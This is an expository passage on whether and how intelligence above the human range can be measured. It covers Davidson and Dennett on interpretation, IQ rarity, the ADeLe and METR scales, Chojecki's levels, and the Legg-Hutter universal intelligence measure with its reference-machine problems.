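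One reason is that we have to learn what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently. We choose between these by assuming that he sees well and is right about most things. Unless we agreed with him about a lot, we couldn't assign him any beliefs, even false ones. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks we have to make it.

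Davidson also considers defining an alien set of concepts as one that is largely true but that nobody can translate into our language. This requires an idea of truth that doesn't depend on translation. We know what makes "snow is white" true in English, but to say what would make a foreign sentence true, we have to restate it in words we understand. Davidson concludes that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation, so the definition fails.

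Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian at all if they told us that Plutonians are thinkers with concepts beyond ours. Even if they said they were translating it, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. The same problem arises for any ladder of minds, and the label "top level" would mean nothing if nobody could interpret the minds there. In Orion's Arm, Davidson's question applies to every link in the chain of hearsay about the highest minds.

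Partial failure is still possible. A mind could talk sensibly with us about tables, comets and algebra but also assert a few things we can't follow, as Nagel's imagined people might find with us. Charity is also a problem when the other mind is better than ours. Davidson's interpreter starts by assigning a speaker's sentences truth conditions that she herself believes obtain, so she couldn't interpret a mind that correctly disagreed with her about nearly everything.

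Nagel regards Davidson as an idealist, someone whose view makes what exists depend on what we can think. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* disputes this, because being able to translate every true sentence doesn't mean being able to conceive of everything. Either way, Davidson's conclusion about evidence could still hold. There might be minds we couldn't interpret, but we might never be justified in identifying one.

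Daniel Dennett's work suggests a reply to that conclusion. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act accordingly. Chess players do this with a computer when they ask which move is best instead of inspecting its circuits. The method requires no translation, and if it predicts behaviour reliably and in detail, Dennett thinks it is correct to say that the thing has beliefs and desires.

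Suppose a strange object enters the solar system, steers around every asteroid in its path, and stops at one icy moon after another to collect fuel. It also emits signals that nobody can decode. We would have good evidence that it can navigate and plan long before anyone understood the signals or knew whether they were language. "Collecting fuel" is already an interpretation, as Davidson could point out, but it is a modest one, and it would be enough to place the object on a criterion-referenced scale of navigation.

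The method works only when we can recognise what the thing is trying to do, and Dennett accepts even a thermostat as a simple case. Deutsch's wolves are a more awkward case, because treating a wolf as a rational hunter predicts well how it will chase a rabbit between trees it has never seen before, yet Deutsch denies that it has any creativity. Anyone who agrees with him would need to see more than success before placing the fuel-collecting object on our level, let alone above it.

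### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* describes the collective form as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals.

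Speed is the easiest to measure. If a mind does in an hour what takes a person a thousand hours, it is a thousand times as fast at that task. Deutsch, McGinn and Davidson could all accept this, because people understand the task.

The size of a collective is just as easy to count, but it doesn't measure how well the collective thinks. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would do only a little better than one. In the discussion below the guide, a participant reported, from his own count of published lists, that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. His count is weak evidence, but if the decline is real,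 headcount is a poor measure of a collective's intelligence, whether or not that explains it.

The philosophers disagree about quality. Bostrom notes that humans can solve any computable problem by carrying out a computer's steps very slowly. Deutsch could conclude that quality is just speed, memory and better knowledge. McGinn would answer that carrying out the steps doesn't give anyone the concept they lack. On his view, differences in quality may be differences of kind, and an examiner can't list concepts she can't form. She could still list problems she recognises but can't solve, because McGinn thinks a mind that can't form the concepts needed for an explanation can often tell that something needs explaining. An examiner who followed Davidson could credit a mind with better ideas only if she shared a background of beliefs with it.

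Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building other minds. He thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. McGinn could agree that a fast mind of our type might build a mind of another type that solved the problem of consciousness, but the builder still wouldn't understand the solution. Indirect reach therefore measures what minds can bring about, and minds with the same indirect reach may understand very different things.

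### An explanation a million years long

Suppose a proof has thirty trillion simple steps. A person checking one step a second without sleeping would need about 950,000 years, while a mind a million times faster would finish within a year. Deutsch would call the proof comprehensible in principle, because we could understand each step and would need only more speed to finish.

A million people could also share the work and finish in about a year. They might then have good reason to believe the result, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a similar, smaller example. A child who knows chess can follow the reasoning that shows checkmate in two moves, but the reasoning for checkmate in four is too long. The child can presumably still understand what "checkmate in four" means. Similarly, people could understand what the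 long proof establishes without following it.

So the proof is comprehensible in the sense that people could follow each step, but no one now alive could hold the argument together well enough to see why the result is true. An examiner needs this second kind of understanding to judge the reasoning herself, and it doesn't help her that she could reach it with a million more years. She is still better off than she would be under McGinn's closure, because somebody might find her a shorter proof.

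A better method can sometimes make a calculation far shorter. Adding the whole numbers from one to a trillion at one a second takes nearly 32,000 years, and a mind a million times faster than ours would still need almost twelve days to add them one by one. A schoolchild who knows to pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, can find the total in a minute.

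## Scales that start from human performance

Most people who build intelligence tests have taken their unit of measurement from human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice by comparing ability to length. We could take the average human foot as the unit and use it to measure everybody's feet, then other objects. A mountain can be 10,000 feet high although nobody has a foot that long. If ability works the same way, a mind above the human range has more units of it than any person. But we can measure a mountain in feet because we can lay one foot after another, and a scale of ability needs an equivalent way to extend beyond the most able person.

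### IQ beyond the last person

An IQ score starts as a count of correct answers. Test makers give the test to a sample of people, rank the results, and convert each rank into a number so that the scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. In symbols,

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the mean. The curve fixes what fraction of people lies above each z, so every IQ corresponds to a degree of rarity.

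| IQ | One person in about | Expected number among 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 180 | 21 million | 400 |
| 195 | 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 76 billion | 0.1 |

The highest-ranked person alive therefore lies about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ of about 195. We can calculate higher scores, but IQ is norm-referenced, meaning that a score reflects a person's rank in a population, and no one holds these higher ranks. The IQ of 6,455 that Bostrom imagines for a machine would correspond to one person in N, where N has almost 39,000 digits.

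An IQ of 195 is far above the range for which there is evidence. A sample of 2,000 people should include two or three with an IQ above 145 and probably nobody above 160. Higher scores depend on assuming that the curve keeps its shape where no one has checked it.

Enthusiasts have written "high-range" tests to measure above the ceiling of ordinary IQ tests, with harder puzzles and usually no time limit. The takers are volunteers, often from societies that admit only high scorers, so their rank among themselves doesn't show where they stand in the general population. The test's author can tie the results to ordinary IQs by asking the volunteers for their scores on other tests, but those tests have lower ceilings. To show that a score of 185 reflects more intelligence than a score of 170, a researcher would also have to find that people with the higher score do better at something other than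 the test. If the normal curve holds that far up, only about 400 people alive are above 180, and most of them have presumably never taken the test. A hard number series can also have several defensible continuations, in which case a high score partly reflects agreement with the author. A high-range test may well rank its takers by how well they solve its puzzles, but there is very little evidence that its top scores measure levels of intelligence.

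An older definition of IQ divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. That score didn't depend on rarity, whereas a modern IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion. The older definition can't measure superhuman minds, because average performance stops rising in adulthood, so there is no age at which the average person can do what such a mind does.

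We could also add machines to the reference population, so that a mind above the human level could be ranked against other machines. But then every new machine would change everyone's score. The ADeLe Team, a group that promotes a rival method, makes this objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests together, based on which models do well on which tests. The index puts all models on one scale, but the scale shifts as models and tests are added or removed. Estimates of how many separate abilities language models have are unstable in the same way. Different researchers, using different models and tests, have found one, two and three. An ability that every model in the sample shares explains none of the differences between them, so the statistics don't reveal it.

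### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, a method designed so that a system's score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. It first rates the questions on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. A rubric for each scale describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks (standard collections of test questions). Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

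A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by plotting the system's success rate at each level and fitting an S-shaped curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science after answering 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. Zhou and colleagues say that testers could add questions at level 7 or 8 for stronger systems without much affecting the scores of weaker ones.

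These levels also have some validity that doesn't come from human success rates. A system with an ability of 2 should usually fail a question that demands 4, and Zhou and colleagues trained predictors on such levels. When one question that GPT-4o got right was paired with one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 88% of the time for familiar types of task and 85% for types it had never seen, according to the ADeLe Team. In principle, levels above the human range could be validated in the same way, by testing whether they predict which systems succeed. People would have to rate the questions and mark the answers, but nobody would have to solve them.

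The difficulty is in writing the rubric. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same scales, describes 5+ as any demand beyond the rubric's highest anchor. But in the supplement to the version of their paper that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues give examples of 5+ tasks that people do, such as writing a few paragraphs of a graduate mathematics textbook on Lie groups or estimating the chance of winning a poker hand against five familiar opponents. The top category therefore contains these tasks and everything harder, including wormholes.

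Levels 7 and 8 might still describe rare human abilities. To describe level 12, an author would have to know what makes one task harder than another when no person can do either, and Marro and colleagues expect people to lose that knowledge in the post-comprehension regime. A language model could do the rating, but it would be applying a rubric that people wrote. The present battery also has a ceiling. If a system answers nearly every 5+ question correctly, its ability is above 5, but its curve can't show how far above. The ADeLe Team says much more powerful models have appeared since the first version and invites other researchers to help define the next version.

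### Counting how few people succeed

Romero and colleagues want the ADeLe levels to have the same human meaning on every scale. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the probability that a randomly chosen living person would answer correctly under exam conditions, and B is a base that says how fast success becomes rarer. With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. An earlier version of the formula, log_B(√B/p), puts every question half a level higher.

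Nobody has tested the whole world, so p has to be an estimate. Romero and colleagues started from five sources of questions with known human success rates:

- PISA 2009, a survey of 15-year-olds in 57 countries
- TIMSS, a survey of mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, with nearly 97,000 people in its main sample, about three-quarters of them in the United States
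- the UK Biobank reasoning test, 13 questions in two minutes, which 168,415 adults took
- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions that 189 residents of the US and UK answered

A language model then estimated what percentage of the world population would answer each question correctly, given the question, its success rate and a description of the people who took it. In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula, and 19% succeeded. The model has to allow for people such as adults who have forgotten their algebra, children who haven't learned it and those who never went to school.

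Romero and colleagues could check this method only on smaller extrapolations. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

We can judge these errors against those from simply assuming that the subgroup's rate holds for everyone. On ICAR, that assumption is off by about 7 points on average, so the language models removed roughly half of the error. On TIMSS, it is off by about 13 points, and most of the models did no better. The raw subgroup rates also tracked the full sample more closely on TIMSS, with an average correlation of 0.83, against 0.71 for the best model. The two sets of figures don't average over exactly the same cases, but they give little reason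 to think the models helped on TIMSS.

On TIMSS, the method's accuracy also varied between groups of countries. For a cluster of mainly Western countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the predictions correlated with the truth at about 0.59. For another cluster, including Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. Romero and colleagues present this as a sign that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance. They may be right, but p is meant to describe the world's population, most of which lives outside the countries where the method worked.

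ADeLe had assumed that the base, B, was 10 for every scale. When Romero and colleagues compared the rubric levels with the estimated success rates, the best-fitting base ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which is the time a task takes. On one scale, understanding other minds, success rose instead of falling as the rated demand increased, probably because there were too few hard questions.

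Each base puts the end of the human range at a different level. If one person in 8.2 billion can solve a question, its level is log_B(8.2 billion), which gives 9.9 when B = 10. With some of the fitted bases, the same person marks these levels:

| Scale | Fitted base | Level at which one living person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12.0 |
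| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

These figures assume that a base fitted to levels 1 to 5 also holds at all higher levels, which is doubtful, especially for the smallest bases. Level 12 would be far beyond every human on one scale and well inside the human range on another. The data also stop far below the top levels. PISA tested at most about 450,000 students, so with B = 10, even a question that only one of them could solve would be at level 5.7.

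If nobody can solve a question, p is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. We can extend the scale slightly by averaging people's chances of success instead of counting the people who succeed. If only one person has any chance, and would succeed once in a hundred attempts, p falls to about one in 820 billion and the level rises to 11.9. But the formula gives no level to questions that nobody has any chance of solving, so it can't rank them by difficulty.

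Romero and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale, with a zero where everybody succeeds. The half-level shift between the two versions of the formula makes this doubtful, since a question at level 4 is twice as high as one at level 2 in one version, but the same questions are at 4.5 and 2.5 in the other. The shift doesn't change the differences between levels, so within the human range this is at best an interval scale of how rare success is. Such a scale is still useful because it would let someone say that a machine reasons at a level that one person in a thousand reaches, instead of saying that it beats "humans" when the humans were graduate students. But the comparison with feet fails at the top of the scale. A surveyor who needs more length can lay the same foot down again, whereas each new level here needs a smaller fraction of people than the last, and the smallest possible fraction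 is one person.

### Hours of human work

Time looks more promising as a scale, because hours can be added together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and the model may take much less. A horizon of two hours is also much easier to explain than an ability of 4.3. As with ADeLe, a fitted S-shaped curve gives the point where the success rate falls to a half. Romero and colleagues report that such curves fit well and cite METR's original finding that horizons doubled about every seven months.

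The ADeLe Team compares the time horizon to its own volume scale, which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. METR timed people doing specific tasks where this was feasible, such as software engineering, instead of estimating the times from a rubric. The team objects that one dimension predicts and explains less than many. As competitors they have an interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit. Ten simple additions take longer than one and leave more room for mistakes, but they require no better understanding of arithmetic. Long tasks may be hard partly because they give people and models more chances to make a mistake.

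METR can measure a task's length only if skilled people finish it. Timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and if that person gives up after 100 hours, the result is only a lower limit on the task's length. This already affects METR's longest measurements. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Sixteen hours is only two working days, which is below the limit of human working time as a unit. The warning reflects the supply of timed tasks, and METR could raise the threshold by timing longer ones.

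Saying that the thirty-trillion-step proof would take a human a million years has a fairly definite meaning, because a person could do any of the steps. We could even calculate a horizon for a system that nobody had tested on such tasks. Suppose it makes one fatal mistake per 1,000 hours' worth of human work on average, and is equally likely to make one at any point. Its chance of getting through t hours' worth is then e^(−t/1000), which falls to a half at about 693 hours, so that is its horizon. Halving its rate of mistakes would double the horizon, which could exceed a human lifetime if the rate were low enough.

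A time horizon measures how long a system can keep doing work that people could do piece by piece. It is a poor measure of performance on tasks that require an idea no human will have. More time wouldn't give a person the idea, so these tasks have no human completion time. Two systems that never make mistakes would both have infinite horizons, even if only one of them could come up with the idea.

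The length of a task also depends on the best method people know. Someone who knows to pair the numbers can add up every number from one to a trillion in a minute. Within the human range, testers can time people who know the standard methods. For a task that nobody has finished, we don't know whether there is a shortcut, so an estimate of a million years could be wrong by almost any factor. A superior mind that found a shortcut would get credit for a million years of work, but if it then explained the shortcut to us, the task's length might fall to a minute.

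### Levels with an open top

Some schemes avoid these problems by not distinguishing levels above the human range. In their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare systems with skilled adults. A competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso system the 99th. The top level, superhuman, is for systems that outperform everyone. These definitions are clear enough for many purposes, but "outperforms everyone" is a single threshold, like Good's, so every machine above it falls in the same class.

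Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, puts much more machinery behind a similar ladder. The name refers to the astronomer Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, through AAI-4, which he calls full artificial general intelligence, to AAI-5, superintelligence. He scores a system on ten axes, such as planning, memory and coordination, and turns each raw result r into a number between 0 and 1:

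x = (r − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor), with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The upper anchor is the performance of an expert team or the maximum on a set of hard challenges. If a tuned language model completes 10 tasks on a given budget and the expert team completes 110, a system that completes 60 scores 0.5. A system that completes 110 and one that completes 11,000 both score 1. Kardashev's own scale doesn't have this problem, because a civilisation can always extract more energy than the last one listed.

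To reach AAI-5, a system also has to beat groups of experts on every family of tasks by a "superhuman margin". Chojecki calculates this margin by dividing the system's average lead by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The margin therefore measures how sure we can be that the system is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is, and a system that is barely ahead can pass if the test is long enough. Suppose the lead is 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 25 tasks the margin is 0.5, and the system fails. On 400 tasks the same lead gives a margin of 2, which is the threshold he suggests.

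Chojecki offers a continuous score for comparing systems within a level. It combines the ten axes with the system's rate of self-improvement, so it could separate two AAI-5 systems that hadn't reached the upper anchor on every axis. But the rate of self-improvement is the rise in the combined score per unit of resources. Once a system reaches the upper anchor on every axis, that score can't rise any more, so its measured rate of self-improvement drops to zero, however fast it is still improving.

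The most natural way to divide the open top of a human scale is to compare a superior mind with ever larger groups of people, starting with one expert, then a team of a hundred, then a whole profession working for a decade. Chojecki's groups of experts are a first step. This method would extend the human range a long way, but the comparisons would be expensive, and the levels would be uneven because a hundred people are rarely a hundred times as good as one. The largest possible group is all of humanity, with as much time as it has. Above that, a scale needs an anchor that isn't human, such as the mathematical ideal of universal AI, which Google DeepMind researchers place at the far end of a continuum that starts at AGI.

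## Mathematical definitions that cover every possible agent

Scales based on human performance don't extend to tasks that no human can do, so some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turned this phrase into an equation. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score because an IQ only compares someone with a group, and the best machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

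### From goals to an equation

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as a trainer teaches a dog a trick with treats instead of explaining it in words. A tester can set almost any goal by choosing an environment that rewards the agent only when it reaches that goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

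Legg and Hutter describe a game in which two coins are tossed each round and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The agent, written π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A computer program or a person pressing keys can supply the rule. The equation includes nothing else about the agent, so its inner structure doesn't affect its score. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a table let an agent succeed in a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it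 did so. People who think intelligence requires understanding will find this unsatisfying, but it is convenient for measuring minds whose reasoning we can't follow, because we can add up a mind's rewards without knowing how it got them.

If agents are scored by adding up their rewards, their ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent effectively plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The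 value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" is every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those that behave randomly. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58 for k = 5.

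They add that good reasoning doesn't always succeed. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will say yes. If the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note, a less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying no. An intelligence measure should therefore reward good guesses on average, across many environments.

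The complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. A reference machine is the computer, real or abstract, relative to which we define complexity. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a trillion random coin flips almost never have a description much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

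Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

An environment can be complex in this sense and still be trivially easy, for example if it is full of intricate detail but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The equation ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation does better, and one that also remembers its last two actions can learn to alternate between them when that brings more reward. An agent that plans two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, which brings no reward at first but a large one on the way down. Deep Blue scores below even the agent with the simple table, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually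 difficult to prove which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank either, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might outscore us.

### The far end of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, whose probability halves with each additional bit of complexity. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted what it saw and lowers the probability of the others. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

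On a given reference machine, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, though other agents can do better in particular environments, such as the one with the stranger and the banknotes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI's Υ is below 1, because one of the environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

This end point allows people to describe machine intelligence as a continuum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by a Google DeepMind group that includes both inventors of the measure, place three landmarks on it:

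- AGI, artificial general intelligence, performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- ASI, artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The report suggests tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years.
- Universal AI is AIXI itself.

The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because otherwise they might build an ASI and ask it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also say that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, so in principle a score can rise smoothly. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

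The continuum orders the three landmarks but doesn't measure the distances between them. AGI and ASI are both defined by comparison with people, and nobody has calculated Υ for a person or a team of experts. Genewein and colleagues say they use the score only as a formal grounding for the idea that general intelligence comes in degrees. They also consider calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it would barely change its performance. That definition is stricter, but it is still a single threshold, like Good's.

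It is also somewhat unclear what the continuum ranks. AIXI is a learning method that starts without any data, whereas a trained language model has already learned from much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we should compare AIXI with the method that trains the model, or give AIXI the same training data.

### Changing the reference machine

The main objection to the measure is that its ranking depends on the reference machine. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that there are only two environments, a and b, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Agent P earns 0.9 in a and 0.1 in b, while agent Q earns 0.5 in a and 1.0 in b. Their scores are

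P: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.228

Q: 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156

so P is more intelligent. Now choose another reference machine, on which b has the short program and a the long one.

| Reference machine | Weight of a | Weight of b | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| With complexities swapped | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.266 |

Q now scores five times as high as P, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

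By a well-known theorem, changing the machine changes complexities by no more than the length of an interpreter, because any universal computer can imitate any other by running one. Even small changes can matter, though, since a shift of three bits was enough to reverse the order of P and Q, and a ten-bit shift can multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand.

In a 2009 paper on bias in formal measures of intelligence, Hibbard highlighted this dependence on the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem. Leike and Hutter then proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. They also proved that an AIXI built for one machine can score almost zero on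 another, where the best agents score almost 1.

In one example environment, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and any other leads to "hell", with no reward ever again. A suitably contrived reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI gets the low score if the environment is chosen so that AIXI's first action leads to hell.

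A bad reference machine can also damage AIXI's reasoning, because AIXI gets its initial beliefs from the machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary rule. As long as following the rule earns a modest reward, AIXI keeps following it, never experiments, and never discovers that the belief is false.

The order of agents comes entirely from the weights given to environments, because dominance cannot rank them. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently at some point, an environment can lead both to that point, then reward one agent's choice forever and punish the other's. Such an environment can be built to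 favour either agent, even one that does nothing.

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's proofs don't refute this, because they use machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt tried to derive a stable set of weights for universal machines from how easily they can imitate one another, but no such set exists. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must also be chosen.

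Another option is a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that common challenges get more weight than rare ones. Legg and Veness describe such a machine as a simulated version of reality. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on as much interesting data as possible, which would in effect make a large trained model the reference machine. This approach would answer the complaint that success averaged over all computable worlds matters little in ours, but it would also reintroduce human judgment, because somebody has to decide which data or parts of the world to include.

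### A test made of random programs

The best evidence that an ordinary reference machine gives sensible results comes from a test that Legg and Veness built, whose score they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Their reference machine uses a programming language with only eight symbols, plus an instruction they added that writes a random symbol. Each environment is a randomly generated program. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight. They discard any program that computes for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They run each remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

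They tested six agents. Over 100,000 rounds per environment, the order from lowest to highest was what they expected:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, with the more sophisticated versions higher
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI

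With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI lost its lead, but the other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly but end up ahead, so its rank depends on the number of rounds. Minor changes to the machine, such as allowing more symbols, made no qualitative difference. MC-AIXI scored higher when it had more computation for planning, as expected.

This test avoids two of the sceptics' premises. A random process generates the questions, so no human has to write them, and the program itself gives out the rewards, so marking requires no understanding. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found many of those with about 30 symbols quite incomprehensible, but they could still score agents on them. An examiner can therefore use such a test to set questions far harder than any she could solve or even understand.

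We lack evidence that the test's scores measure intelligence in minds above ours. Legg and Veness could call the order sensible because they already had good reasons to expect it. We would have no such expectations about two minds far above us. Legg and Veness also tried only one reference machine, apart from small variations, and call the result a single data point, though they take some comfort in its being the first machine they tried.

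More troublingly, people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning in a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people, and they regard that test as a significant departure from the universal measure. They may be right, but if their own test gave the same result, it would have the same problem that the Sentience Quotient had with honeybees. We would have to conclude either that a simple learning program is as intelligent as a person or that the test misses much of what we mean by intelligence.

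### Where the weight goes

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. A shorter description might always exist, and we can't always tell whether a candidate program will finish running. One way round this is to count running time as part of complexity, as Hernández-Orallo did in the C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has one of 14. These ratings don't depend on how many people solve the puzzles, so they could in principle extend above the human range. But finding the complexity of one program with 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Veness avoid the calculation by sampling, so they never know how complex any particular environment is.

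The weights cause a separate problem because they give very complex environments little influence on the score. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, while one of 100 bits has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰. Complex environments count for more as a group because there are so many of them. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. However, all the weights add up to at most 1, so the environments beyond some level of complexity have a combined weight of less than a millionth.

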